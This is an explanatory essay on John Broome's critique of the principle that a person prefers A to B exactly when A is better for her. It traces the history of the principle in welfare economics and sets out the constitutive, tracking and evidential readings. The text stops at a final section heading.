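# Do people always prefer what is better for them? John Broome on preference and well-being

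## What does the principle say, and did Broome believe it?

Welfare economics judges whether policies and institutions leave people better or worse off. To do this, economists need some way of telling what is good for a person, and they nearly always go by what she prefers. In *Ethics out of Economics*, the philosopher John Broome (1999) gives his own toothbrushing as a case where this goes wrong. He brushes thoroughly twice a day because he believes this keeps his teeth healthy, but his dentist has lately been hinting that so much brushing wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers thorough brushing to a quick brush even though thorough brushing is worse for him.

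The case tells against a principle that much of welfare economics takes for granted:

> **Preference-satisfaction principle.** A is better for a person than B if and only if she prefers A to B.

Broome formulates this principle to reject it. He writes that it is "obviously false, and no one really believes it". So "Broome's principle" can only refer to his statement of other people's view.

Broome was a professor of economics at Bristol, then a professor of philosophy at St Andrews and later at Oxford. His books include *Weighing Goods* (1991), which applies techniques from economics to the foundations of utilitarianism, and *Weighing Lives* (2004), on how to weigh people's lives against each other and against other good things.

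### His versions of it

Broome gives the principle several names in his writings, and the versions are not quite equivalent. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) calls it the "preference-satisfaction condition on wellbeing". He presents it as one half of ordinalism, the doctrine in economics that well-being follows preference and that we can know about well-being only from preferences. Under this condition, what a person prefers and what is better for her always coincide, but the condition leaves open why.

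Broome calls the principle "preferencism" in *Modern utilitarianism*, a survey he wrote in 1998 for a dictionary of economics and law. The content is the same, except that he compares states of affairs rather than the alternatives facing a particular person. He says preferencism in this form has few defenders, because most writers fall back on the preferences a person would have if she were rational and well informed.

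The "preference-satisfaction theory of good" in the 1999 book is a stronger claim. Broome gives the biconditional, then adds that the theory also requires that a person's preferring A is what makes A better for her. An "if and only if" statement cannot express this requirement. For example, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but this does not establish which fact explains the other. Ten years later, in *Why economics needs ethical theory*, Broome kept almost the same name (the "preference-satisfaction" theory of wellbeing) and defined the theory by the stronger claim alone.

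The bare biconditional is the version to focus on, because the stronger theory implies it. A counterexample to the biconditional therefore counts against both.

Broome's remark that no one really believes the principle seems to conflict with his complaint, twenty years later, that economists rely on it. In *Lessons from economics* (2019), he writes that economists "tend to assume" the biconditional, and suggests that they may either hold that a person's good consists in the satisfaction of her preferences or suppose that she decides what to prefer by working out what is better for her. The two remarks are consistent if the assumption is mostly a habit. In the 1999 book, Broome describes welfare economists as moving from "she prefers it" to "she is better off with it" almost without noticing. Presumably, few of them would defend that step if presented with the toothbrush example. They would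 say that they had meant informed preferences all along, a refined view that has defenders, including Fumagalli in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*.

Broome denies that people's preferences always match their well-being, but in the 2009 paper he grants that preferences are a good indicator of it in many contexts. He also names cases where they are a poor indicator, such as decisions about how much to pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying.

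### What "better for" and "prefers" mean

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for her, and A is better for her than B when she is better off with A. In ordinary speech, "good for you" often has a narrower, prudential sense. People call exercise good for you even if you hate it, because of its later benefits, but they don't usually call an evening of mere fun good for you. If the principle used this narrow sense, it would clearly be false, since people prefer many things simply because they are fun.

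Broome therefore takes "better for" broadly, to cover anything worth a person's having. Fun counts for its own sake, and her tastes count because they help determine what she gets out of things. If kayaking thrills her more than mountain climbing does, then kayaking is better for her. This reading rules out many easy counterexamples. In those that remain, such as the toothbrush case, the person herself would agree, once she knew the facts, that she had chosen badly.

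Broome borrows a definition of "prefers" that often appears in economics books. A person prefers A to B if she would choose A given a choice between them. This definition is dispositional, meaning that it concerns what she would do, so she can have a preference between two jobs that nobody has offered her.

The definition needs one adjustment to account for indifference. In a story that Broome credits to the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey stands halfway between two equally delicious bales of hay, cannot decide between them, and hesitates until it dies. The definition correctly implies that the donkey prefers neither bale, since it would choose neither. But a person who is indifferent between two identical tins of soup just takes one, and the definition wrongly implies that she prefers the one she takes. It therefore has to distinguish choosing a thing because one prefers it from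 picking a thing when one would as readily have picked the other. Broome is confident that someone can make this repair and does not spend time on it.

Other writers define preference differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation, which concerns how a person rates two things rather than which one she would take. In *John Broome*, an annotated list of his publications, Broome (2023) describes a 2006 paper in which he himself identifies a core notion of preference as a sort of comparative desire. The choice of definition affects what counts as a counterexample. A smoker might rate stopping above carrying on but still light another cigarette. On the dispositional definition she prefers to smoke, and if smoking is worse for her, the principle fails. On the evaluative definition she prefers to stop, so her case doesn't count against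 the principle. The toothbrush case counts against it on either definition, because Broome both chose the thorough brushing and rated it higher. This report uses the dispositional definition, partly because economists use it and partly because other people can observe choices.

The word "satisfaction" can mislead too. A preference is satisfied when the thing preferred comes about, whether or not the person feels anything. Broome gives the example of a parent who prefers that her children prosper after her death. If they do, her preference is satisfied, but she feels no satisfaction, because she is dead. Someone who confuses satisfying a preference with feeling satisfied will mistake the principle for a kind of hedonism, the view that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain.

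### Why it compares two things

The principle is about pairs of options. Broome also considers a simpler-looking view that takes wants one at a time, on which a thing is good for a person if and only if she wants it. He thinks this view is no more true than the comparative principle and "a lot more useless", and he uses the example of a thirsty person to show why.

She wants water, Coca-Cola and beer. Suppose you know all of her wants, including quantities and mixtures: either a half-pint or a pint of water would suit her, she would welcome a litre of beer, and she doesn't want beer and Coke together. Suppose too that whatever she wants is good for her. You still can't tell which drink to give her, because several would be good for her and you can give her only one.

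What you lack is her preferences, which put the drinks in an order. Perhaps a pint of beer comes above a pint of water, and a half-pint of Coke with a half-pint of water comes above a half-pint of beer. Given the order, and given the preference-satisfaction principle, your task is plain: move her as far up the order as you can. (The order still leaves open how much better each drink is than the next.)

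The same lesson holds for rival accounts of well-being. Suppose a thief steals a lottery prize before the winner learns that she has won, so the theft never causes her a bad sensation. A hedonist who thinks that only bad sensations can be bad for her must conclude that the theft did her no harm. But a hedonist who compares how much pleasure she has with and without the prize can easily see that it did. Broome advises philosophers to think comparatively, as he thinks economists do by instinct.

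### The two directions

An "if and only if" joins two claims, and it is easy to lose one of them in a paraphrase. "People always prefer what is better for them" is a paraphrase of this kind. In the 1993 paper Broome comes close to it when he describes one way of defending the condition, which is to say that "it happens that people prefer what would be better for them". Taken strictly, those words cover only the first of these claims:

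- **Better implies preferred.** If A is better for her than B, she prefers A to B.
- **Preferred implies better.** If she prefers A to B, A is better for her than B.

The toothbrush example contradicts both claims, because Broome prefers the thorough brush even though the quick one is better for him. The two claims are different, but they can look the same because the most familiar counterexamples all contradict both.

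Suppose that "better implies preferred" holds for some person without exception, and suppose that she prefers A to B. What follows about her well-being?

1. If B were better for her than A, she would prefer B to A, because she prefers whatever is better.
2. She prefers A to B, and nobody prefers each of two things to the other.
3. So B is not better for her than A.

In other words, the argument shows only that A is not worse for her than B. To conclude that A is better for her, we would also need the premise that one of any two options is always better for her than the other. Two kinds of pairs make that premise false.

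One sort is a tie. A woman might have two routes to work that are equally good for her in every respect, including the pleasure she takes in them, and still have a settled preference for the one that goes past the church. She would switch if the other route saved her a minute, so she never fails to prefer what is better. But she also prefers the church route when it isn't better. A defender of the principle might insist that she must get something extra from that route, or she wouldn't prefer it. Since her pleasure and the journey are the same either way, the only extra left is that she gets what she prefers. Anyone who counts that as a benefit is no longer just describing her choices, but claiming that preferring a thing makes it better.

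The other sort is a pair of options that have no ranking. Broome prefers an academic's life to a financial adviser's because an academic has some slight chance of adding to knowledge, and he would expect a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. He doubts that there is any fact about which life is better. Lives contain different kinds of goods, and he thinks no objective scale ranks every quantity of one kind against every quantity of another. If he is right, he can prefer the academic life even though it isn't better, and he hasn't failed to prefer a better one.

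Broome calls the two options in such a pair "incommensurate" because neither seems better and yet they do not seem equally good. He compares them to two colours that do not seem equally red, though neither seems redder. A small improvement to one option shows how this differs from a tie. Saving a minute on one of the two routes to work makes it the better route, whereas a slightly higher salary need not make the academic life better than the adviser's. In a 2021 paper, Broome argues that incommensurateness is really vagueness in the word "better". On that account, the claim that the academic life is better is indeterminate rather than plainly false, but a person's preference for that life is still no reason to conclude that it is better.

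Exact ties are probably rare outside invented examples, but pairs of options with no ranking seem common, at least among larger choices such as which career to follow or which city to live in. The difference between the two claims therefore matters in practice.

Likewise, if "preferred implies better" holds without exception, a person never prefers the worse of two things, but she may still have no preference when one is better for her. For example, she may be indifferent between two savings accounts because she has not noticed that one pays more interest. So even if economists found that nobody ever preferred the worse of two options, they would not have established the principle. They would also have to show that people are never indifferent between a better thing and a worse one, and that they never have a preference between two things when neither is better for them.

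## Why did economists come to accept the principle?

Economists first understood well-being as pleasure. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher who first set out utilitarianism clearly, was a hedonist about well-being. He seems to have thought of pleasure and pain as quantities that one could add and subtract. William Stanley Jevons brought this view into economics in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), where he wanted to treat economics as a "Calculus of Pleasure and Pain". He relied on Bentham for measurement, accepting in the chapter *Theory of Pleasure and Pain* that the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time.

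Wants were already part of the theory. Jevons describes the problem of economics as satisfying our wants to the utmost with the least effort, and then restates it, "in other words", as maximising pleasure. These are different aims unless people want only pleasure. A mountaineer determined to reach a summit can satisfy that want and still be miserable throughout.

### From pleasure to preference

Pleasure was hard to measure. In *Principles of Economics*, Alfred Marshall took utility to be "correlative to Desire or Want", and he measured a desire by the price a person would pay to fulfil it. He was clear that this method was indirect, since the economist measures only the effects of a state of mind.

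Marshall's successor at Cambridge, A. C. Pigou, worked in the same way. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), Pigou still held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and he turned to money because he needed something that science could measure. He took what a person will pay for a thing to indicate how strongly she desires it, and the strength of her desire to indicate how much satisfaction she will get.

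Pigou knew that the second step could fail. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, he points out that people sometimes desire things that don't satisfy them, and that pleasures don't always motivate people in proportion to their size (Pigou 1951). So when someone chooses A over B, he concludes only that she expects more satisfaction from A. He also trusted money as a measure of satisfaction only for small comparisons. If his income is £1,000, then £2 spent on a little more of one good probably brings him twice the satisfaction of £1 spent on a little more of another. But nobody supposes that his whole income brings him only 1,000 times the satisfaction of his last pound.

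One of Pigou's examples counts against the preference-satisfaction principle. Two undergraduates with the same temperament make the same tour of the Continent, one staying in youth hostels and the other in luxury hotels, and each is used to his circumstances. Pigou doubts that the rich one has a better time, but he adds that a man may still prefer, at any given moment, to have more rather than less. If Pigou is right, people above a moderate income can go on preferring more money even when it would do little for their well-being in the long run.

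Broome says that in the first decades of the twentieth century, economists stopped talking about mental states and learnt to put their theories in terms of preferences. This made the theory neater. To predict whether someone will buy tea or coffee at given prices, you need to know which she would choose, but not how much pleasure either would give her. Economists also claimed that the new theory rested on firmer evidence, because they could observe preferences but not pleasure or pain. Broome cites Lionel Robbins's 1932 essay for this claim.

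Ordinalism grew out of this way of thinking. It combines the preference-satisfaction principle with the principle that preferences are our only evidence about well-being. It is called ordinalism because a person's preferences give the order of her options but not how much she prefers one to another. Most ordinalists also inferred that nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) treats this conclusion as absurd enough to refute ordinalism.

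The principle about evidence does not imply the one about well-being. Pigou remarked that if someone destroyed all the thermometers, temperatures would still be comparable in principle. Likewise, if preferences were our only evidence about well-being, some people could still prefer what is worse for them, but we would never know. This may be part of why economists so easily accepted both principles, since anyone who accepts the one about evidence will never find a counterexample to the other.

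Preferences are also probably not our only evidence of what is good for someone. Broome's dentist learnt something about what is good for Broome by looking at teeth. An ordinalist could reply that worn teeth are bad for Broome only because he prefers healthy ones, but the ordinalist would then be relying on that preference, rather than Broome's preference for thorough brushing, as a guide to what is good for him.

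### Revealed preference and preference autonomy

Paul Samuelson, an American economist, took the emphasis on observation further from 1938 onwards. His revealed preference theory starts from what people buy. Its simplest form is a rule of consistency. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she never buys the second basket when she could afford the first.

Suppose apples and oranges cost £1 each, and a shopper with £10 buys eight apples and two oranges. She could have had four apples and six oranges, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. Later, apples go up to £2 and she spends £14 on the second basket. She is still consistent, because the first basket would now cost £18. But if oranges had gone up to £2 instead, and she had spent £16 on the second basket, she would have broken the rule, because she could have had the first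 basket for £12.

Samuelson's rule contains no assumption about welfare. A shopper who reliably buys food that makes her ill still obeys it. To learn about her welfare from her purchases, an economist has to assume both that her choices show her preferences and that satisfying her preferences makes her better off. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, describes a "received view" in economics that includes both assumptions, which together imply that a person is better off with whatever she chooses. On the dispositional definition of preference, the first assumption is fairly safe except in cases of indifference. The second is half of the preference-satisfaction principle, and Samuelson's rule does not support it.

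John Harsanyi, an economist who did much to shape modern utilitarianism, adopted the second assumption as a moral principle, which he called "preference autonomy". He wrote in 1977 that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He set aside preferences that rest on ignorance or bad reasoning. Broome remarks in *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?* (2010) that it was natural for Harsanyi, as an economist, to argue in terms of preferences.

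The idea that good depends on desire is much older than economics. Hobbes wrote in 1651 that a man calls good whatever he desires. But Heathwood thinks economists adopted the idea most firmly, and that the important step was when they came to regard the satisfaction of preferences as well-being itself, whereas Pigou had regarded it as a sign of well-being. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, reports that welfare economists still commonly infer preferences from choices and judge welfare by whether people get what they prefer, although some critics now want them to look at people's opportunities instead.

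### The case for the principle

A better reason than habit for accepting the principle is that it requires no expert on the good life. Suppose a city can build either a concert hall or a swimming pool. An economist who judged well-being by a list of worthwhile things would have to decide how music compares with exercise. If she goes by preferences, she can leave that to the residents. The philosopher Richard Arneson has called the good on this kind of view "an empty basket", which each person fills according to her own considered evaluations. Alex Voorhoeve quotes the phrase and sets out this case in order to criticise it. He objects that people also care about which preferences they have and can change them.

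The principle also makes welfare measurable. Economists have plenty of data on what people buy, and if choices show preferences and preferences determine well-being, they can use the same data to work out who gains from a new tax or a new railway. Fanciullo suspects that this is the only motivation for the received view. The argument was stronger in Robbins's day, because many economists have since come to think that they can measure happiness, at least roughly, by asking people about it. Ease of measurement is also only a reason to use preferences as an indicator of well-being, not a reason to believe that the indicator is always right.

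The argument philosophers take most seriously is about engagement. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that what is valuable for a person must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to see how a lifetime of opera could be good for someone who is not moved by it at all. Heathwood uses this thought to explain that friendship and knowledge seem good for everybody because nearly everybody wants them. If we imagine a person who has no interest in either, it is at least as plausible that they would do her no good as that they would.

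The engagement argument, however, does not support the whole principle. Railton's condition limits what can be good for a person at all, but it does not imply that, of two things she finds attractive, the one she prefers is better for her. Broome can accept this condition too, as his kayaking example shows.

### Two words with two meanings

Broome thinks that the principle also owes some of its success to the word "utility", which economists use in two ways. When they evaluate policies, they often write the value of a state of affairs as W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), where u₁ is the first person's utility, u₂ the second's, and so on. Here a person's utility is her well-being. But in the theory of how people behave, utility is a number that represents preferences:

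> U(A) > U(B) if and only if she prefers A to B.

For this purpose any numbers in the right order will do. We can give Broome's thorough brushing a utility of 2 and a quick brush 1, or 700 and 3. Either way he gets more utility from thorough brushing by definition, whatever it does to his teeth. Someone who runs the two uses together can easily accept this argument:

1. She prefers A to B if and only if A has more utility for her.
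2. A has more utility for her if and only if A is better for her.
3. So she prefers A to B if and only if A is better for her.

The first premise is true by definition if utility represents preferences, and the second is true by definition if utility is well-being. Neither meaning makes both premises true by definition, so the argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion.

The ambiguity causes more trouble when choices involve risk. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities). Besides ranking outcomes, these utilities fix how large one difference in utility is relative to another. Many economists took them to measure amounts of well-being.

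Broome illustrates this assumption with an example in which the goodness of a person's day is the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. She can have one hour for certain, or an even chance of two hours or none. Both options average one hour, so if utility measures her good, they are equally good for her. Yet the certain hour may well be better, because it carries no risk. If her preferences give each outcome a utility equal to the square root of the hours, the certain hour has a utility of 1 and the gamble has ½ × √2 + ½ × 0, or about 0.71, so she prefers the certain hour. Her preferences fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but her utility is not proportional to her good.

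Kenneth Arrow, another economist, saw in 1951 that the theorem gives these utilities no special ethical significance. Harsanyi disagreed. He wrote in 1975 that such a function does more than record a person's attitude to risk, because "as its name shows, it is a utility function", and so it indicates how much importance she attaches to her goals. That is an argument from a label that economists chose themselves. (Broome says that Harsanyi's own work contained a much better argument, which Harsanyi did not use here.)

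Harsanyi's remark is good evidence that the word "utility" misled one eminent economist. It is harder to know how many others it misled, but Pigou had complained before Broome that some economists used the word for both satisfactions and "desiredness" without distinguishing them.

The case of the parent who wants her children to prosper after her death showed that "satisfaction" has a similar double meaning. An economist brought up on Bentham could therefore start to describe well-being as the satisfaction of preferences without noticing that he had changed his theory as well as his wording. On the new theory, things that a person never experiences can make her better off.

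### Does relying on preferences avoid value judgements?

Economists also like to rely on preferences because doing so seems to spare them from making value judgements. Broome replies, in *Why economics needs ethical theory*, that they still make them. An economist who says that interest rates ought to go up is taking a position on a conflict between lenders, who would gain, and borrowers, who would lose, so her claim is an ethical one. Talking about efficiency doesn't avoid such conflicts, since even free trade harms some people.

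Before an economist can weigh gains against losses, she needs to know what counts as a gain for a person. Some people would say pleasure, others virtue or achievement. "Whatever the person prefers" is another answer to the same question, so an economist who adopts it is taking a position that needs as much defence as the others.

Broome's main illustration is the value of life. Economists often measure this by what people will pay to avoid danger. Poor people have less to pay with, so the method implies that lives in India are less valuable than lives in Britain. Some economists present this as a conclusion of economics alone, which ethics may then override. Broome answers that economics has no source of "ought" apart from ethics, so economics alone cannot reach such a conclusion. The example works well against the claim that economics is ethically neutral, but less well against the preference-satisfaction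 principle, which compares options for one person. To conclude that one life is worth more than another, an economist must also assume that a pound represents the same amount of good for everyone.

An economist could accept all of this and still defend her practice by arguing that she has to make some ethical commitment, and that letting people judge for themselves is the least controversial one. This is a good reply in everyday cases. We can find out which soup a customer would enjoy without a theory of well-being, and Broome agrees that preferences are a good guide in many contexts.

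But the reply can mean two things. One is that people should make their own decisions. The liberal and democratic reasons for this don't depend on the principle, because you can think that a smoker is entitled to smoke and also that smoking is worse for her.

Or it may mean that each person is the best judge of her own good. Her preferences would then be good evidence of what is good for her, but people themselves recognise exceptions. They go to doctors and financial advisers because they think these experts know better. Broome adds another exception, the value of a person's own life, which depends on how the good of its different periods adds up and on whether earlier years should count for more than later ones. Most people have no worked-out view on such questions. Someone who asks for advice about them thinks her present preferences may be wrong, so an economist who treats those preferences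 as final is not really deferring to her judgement.

The principle is also controversial. Hedonists reject it, as does anyone who thinks that knowledge or virtue is good for people whether or not they want it, and even many of its defenders apply it only to idealised preferences. Nearly everyone could accept the weaker claim that preferences are usually good evidence of well-being. That is enough to justify a lot of ordinary economics, such as estimating what shoppers lose when the price of bread goes up. But for pensions or risks to life, an economist would first have to judge whether people are likely to know what is good for them, which is the kind of judgement she had hoped to avoid.

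## Does preferring something make it better, or do people merely tend to prefer what is better?

If people always preferred what is better for them, there would have to be a reason. In his 1993 paper, Broome considers two. The first is that a person's well-being consists in getting what she prefers, so a thing is better for her because she prefers it (the constitutive reading of the preference-satisfaction principle). The second is that well-being is independent of preference, but people happen to prefer what is better for them (the tracking reading).

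Suppose a woman prefers a flat by the park to one by the station. On the constitutive reading, her preference makes the park flat better for her. On the tracking reading, the park flat is better for some other reason, perhaps that she will sleep properly there, and her preference only shows that she has noticed it is better.

The constitutive reading needs a philosophical argument about what well-being is, such as Railton's point that nothing can be good for a person if it has no appeal to her. The tracking reading needs evidence that people know what is good for them and care about it enough to prefer it. We can collect that evidence only if we can tell how well off people are without relying on their preferences. Ordinalists deny that we can do this, so they seem to be left with the constitutive reading.

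The two readings are also open to different counterexamples. If well-being is getting what you prefer, you could never be worse off with what you prefer, so one convincing example refutes the constitutive reading, even if it is invented. The tracking reading is a claim about how people actually are, so only real exceptions count against it, and if those are rare we can still use it as a rule of thumb.

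Fumagalli mentions that some welfare economists avoid the choice by using "welfare", like "utility", only as a technical term for a person's preference ranking. But then we can no longer use the principle to tell whether anyone's life is going better.

### Why the tracking reading has exceptions

Broome argues that anyone who adopts the tracking reading has to weaken the principle, because if well-being is independent of preference, the two are "bound to diverge" sometimes.

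Even if preferring something and its being better for you are separate matters, the two might still always coincide. The prices on a shop's shelves and in its till are separate records, but in a small shop with a careful owner they might match for years. In a supermarket some will almost certainly differ, because there are thousands of items and the staff get tired. Broome gives a similar reason to expect mismatches when he says that in practice people make mistakes, lack information and fail to be fully rational. Hardly anyone would deny this. It doesn't tell us how often people go wrong, but a single case is enough to refute the claim that people prefer something if and only if it is better for them.

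Broome therefore replaces the principle with something like this:

> A is better for a person than B if she prefers A to B and her preference is rational and well informed.

This weakened principle is weaker than it looks, because it keeps only the claim that if she prefers something, it is better for her, and it covers only preferences she actually has. Broome's preference for thorough brushing was ill informed, so the principle doesn't apply to it, and we can't use it to show that a quick brush would be better for him. To show that, we would need his idealised preference, the one he would have if he knew what his dentist knows.

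The weakened principle still needs support. Information and good reasoning help a person see what would be better for her, but they don't obviously make her prefer it. She might see it but care more about something else, such as her children. So a defender of the tracking reading needs a premise about what people aim at, as well as premises about what they know.

### Does the preference answer to the good?

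A different problem with the constitutive reading is the order of explanation. Suppose a woman with a bad knee has to choose between an operation and a course of injections. After reading about both and asking her doctor, she concludes that she will walk more easily after the operation. She prefers the operation because she thinks it is better for her, but on the constitutive reading it is better for her because she prefers it, so the explanation seems circular.

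Her belief that the operation is better produces her preference, and the preference then makes the belief true. This isn't quite circular, because she can hold the belief before it is true, but it has the odd result that she can't go wrong. If she had misread a leaflet and settled on the injections, the injections would have been better for her. And while she was making up her mind, she had nothing to find out, since neither treatment was better until she preferred it.

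Van Roojen (1996) points out that our ordinary practice of valuing things includes sometimes thinking we have judged wrongly. He concludes that people's unfiltered preferences can't plausibly be irrefutable evidence of what is valuable.

A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that it should apply only to things people prefer for their own sake, and that the woman prefers the operation only as a means to walking easily. Preference utilitarians, who base value on people's preferences, already restrict their theory in this way, as Rabinowicz explains in *Värde grundat på preferens* (1996). With this restriction, the woman can be wrong about the operation, because it may not help her to walk, but if she prefers walking easily to limping for its own sake, she can't be wrong that it is better for her.

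This reply doesn't cover every case, because people also seem to use their judgement about things they want for their own sake. Someone might come to prefer a more solitary life because she has decided that solitude is worth having. If you asked her what is good about it, she would mention the quiet and the independence, not her own preference.

Rabinowicz answers a similar worry about preference utilitarianism by distinguishing the features for which we value a thing from whatever gives those features their value. He uses chess as an example. A move is legal because of what the move is and where the pieces stand, but those facts make it legal only because people uphold the rules of chess. Similarly, the defender can say that quiet and independence are what is good about solitude, and that they are good for this woman because she prefers a life that has them. She can then give her reasons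 without mentioning her preference.

This shows that the constitutive reading allows people to have reasons for their preferences. It is less helpful with a person who is still wondering whether solitude is worth having and thinks she could get the answer wrong. The defender will probably have to say that the person is trying to work out what she would prefer if she knew more or thought about it for longer. That may be right, but it makes her well-being depend on an idealised preference rather than her current one.

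The constitutive reading is most plausible for simple likes and dislikes. Nobody judges that coffee would be better for her than tea and then begins to like the taste. Fanciullo distinguishes a person's genuine preferences, which take into account only what attracts or repels her, from her behavioural preferences, which take into account everything that moves her to act. In an example he takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Jill would love some wine with her dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. She genuinely prefers the wine but behaviourally prefers the water. In Fanciullo's view, behavioural preferences are closely connected with choice, and genuine preferences with welfare. If he is right, the preferences that could constitute someone's well-being are not always the ones she acts on.

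The defender's replies also take her some way from the principle that economists use. In the toothbrush case, she can appeal to Broome's preference for healthy teeth, as an ordinalist might. Fumagalli mentions a defence of this kind, on which satisfying an ill-informed preference can leave a person worse off because it frustrates weightier preferences. But Broome still prefers thorough brushing, and the defender has just agreed that it is worse for him, so she has given up the preference-satisfaction principle. She can still hold that his well-being consists in satisfying his more basic preferences. However, economists can't easily infer these from his purchases, because people buy toothbrushes and many other things only as means to something else.

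### Is it the satisfaction that is good, or the thing?

The constitutive reading also leaves open what is good when someone gets what she prefers. Suppose people want the rainforest to survive, and not just because it is useful to them. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, ask what a preference utilitarian should then count as valuable in itself. The satisfaction interpretation counts people's getting what they want, while the object interpretation counts the rainforest's survival. Given what people want, neither can happen without the other, but they are different facts because people might have wanted something else.

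Österberg, who seems to have been the first to notice the difference, favours the satisfaction interpretation, and Rabinowicz favours the object interpretation. One of Rabinowicz's arguments is about motivation. Suppose you want to understand the theory of relativity out of sheer curiosity. You want the understanding, and you may not care at all about having one more satisfied desire. But if only satisfaction has value, the understanding you want has no value.

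He also adapts an argument that Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, used against hedonism. If a person's only preference were that her preferences be satisfied, she would have no preferences to satisfy. So the satisfaction interpretation depends on people wanting things like knowledge and rainforests, yet on that interpretation, none of these things has value in itself. Rabinowicz allows that satisfaction might be one valuable thing among others, since many people seem to care about getting their way for its own sake. But he finds it hard to understand how satisfaction could be the only valuable thing.

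The two interpretations give different answers about a world in which nobody cares about rainforests. On the satisfaction interpretation, a rainforest there has no value unless it satisfies some other preference. On Rabinowicz's version of the object interpretation, value depends on our actual preferences, and we might prefer that the rainforest survive even in a world where nobody cared about it. If so, its survival there would still be valuable.

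Sven Danielsson pointed out to Rabinowicz that the comparison with chess fails here, because the legal move might have been illegal if people had adopted different rules. Rabinowicz therefore uses a comparison with the metre, which Krister Bykvist suggested. His umbrella is one metre long, and it would still have been that length if people had used the word "metre" for something longer.

McNaughton and Garrard (1996) find neither interpretation plausible. They object that Rabinowicz's version isn't a form of utilitarianism, because utilitarians think that what matters is how well people and other sentient beings fare, but on his view even a world without preferences could be valuable. McNaughton and Garrard think the satisfaction interpretation comes naturally from asking what it is for someone to fare well, since one answer is that her rational preferences about her own life are satisfied.

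Their objection also matters for the preference-satisfaction principle, because that principle is about what is good for a person. Someone who wants the rainforest to survive isn't necessarily better off if it does. And if she had hated being alone, solitude presumably wouldn't have been good for her, so the comparison with chess fits one person's well-being better than the comparison with the metre.

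Van Roojen suggests a version of the object interpretation that concerns the good of a person. Perhaps what is good for her is the thing she wants, rather than the fact that she gets it. Understanding relativity would then be part of what makes her life go well. This seems closer to how people think about their own lives, and it avoids Butler's problem. But van Roojen adds that her wanting the understanding might either make it good for her or be evidence that it is. If her wanting it is only evidence, this version is a form of the tracking reading.

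### Preferences as evidence

In the most developed form of the tracking reading, preferences are evidence of what is good for people. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, start from cost-benefit analysis, which uses what people will pay to infer what they prefer, and what they prefer to infer their welfare. They think it obvious that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. So they conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction. But if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so, their preferences are still reliable indicators of what is good for them.

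Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the conditions in the version that Hausman later developed. A person's choices are evidence of what is good for her when:

1. she has true beliefs about what her options are;
2. she is competent at judging what is good for her;
3. she is aiming at her own good.

Hersch illustrates the three conditions with a drink that contains arsenic. A person who meets all of them won't drink it. Someone who doesn't know what arsenic is might drink it, and so might someone in such distress that she wrongly thinks death would be good for her. A third person might drink it knowing it will kill her, because her death is the only way to convince the authorities that there is arsenic in the water supply of millions. None of these three choices shows that the drink was good for the person who chose it.

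On this view, economists don't have to claim that people always prefer what is better for them, but they do have to check whether the conditions hold, at least roughly, in the kind of case they are dealing with. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, concludes that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare. That may be too strong, since there can also be democratic reasons to satisfy them, as Hersch notes.

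### Can welfare economics do without a theory of welfare?

The evidential view would be especially useful if it let economists promote welfare without first settling what welfare is. To check whether someone is a competent judge of her own good, though, they need some idea of what her good is. Hausman accepts this but thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. Hedonists can accept these platitudes, and so can people who think well-being consists in getting what you want.

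Hersch suggests a charitable explanation of why economists who already have the platitudes would still need people's choices. Platitudes cover only easy cases, but economists can use those cases to find out when people choose well. They can then rely on people's choices in similar cases that no platitude covers, such as whether school uniforms should be made of cotton or polyester.

Hersch objects that this reasoning supports other measures of well-being just as well, such as surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. It is a platitude that people are often good judges of that, and we can also use platitudes to decide when to distrust their answers. In one experiment that Hersch cites, people who had just found a dime on a photocopier reported being much happier with their lives as a whole. Nobody thinks a dime makes that much difference, so we can discount their answers.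 But when choices and surveys disagree and platitudes support both, Hausman's view gives us no reason to rely on one rather than the other.

Hersch thinks this happens with economic growth. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that the association between income and happiness is much weaker across countries and over time than within a country. Other economists have disputed the finding, and Easterlin has defended it. If he is right, a government that judges well-being by national income will value growth much more than one that judges it by reported satisfaction. Hersch concludes that policy-makers in such cases must commit themselves to a theory of well-being, choose a measure on practical grounds such as ease of use, or give up trying to promote well-being through policy.

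We don't always need a theory to decide which of two conflicting measures to believe. If two thermometers give different readings and one is in the sun, we know which to believe without a theory of heat, and the case of the dime is similar. But we may need a theory of well-being to judge economic growth. Suppose people in a rich country know what a higher income would buy and want it for themselves, but are no more satisfied with their lives once they have it. If well-being is satisfaction with life, they misjudged what would be good for them. If it is getting what you want, they are better off, and the surveys didn't measure the improvement. People who hold either view can accept every platitude about enjoyment and illness, so the platitudes don't settle which view is right.

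Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, recommends using preferences only cautiously as indicators of well-being. An economist who follows this advice can recommend cheaper bread or cleaner water without any theory of welfare. But if Easterlin is right, she can't say whether a higher national income would make people in a rich country better off until she has a view of what well-being is.

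## How often do people choose what is worse for them?

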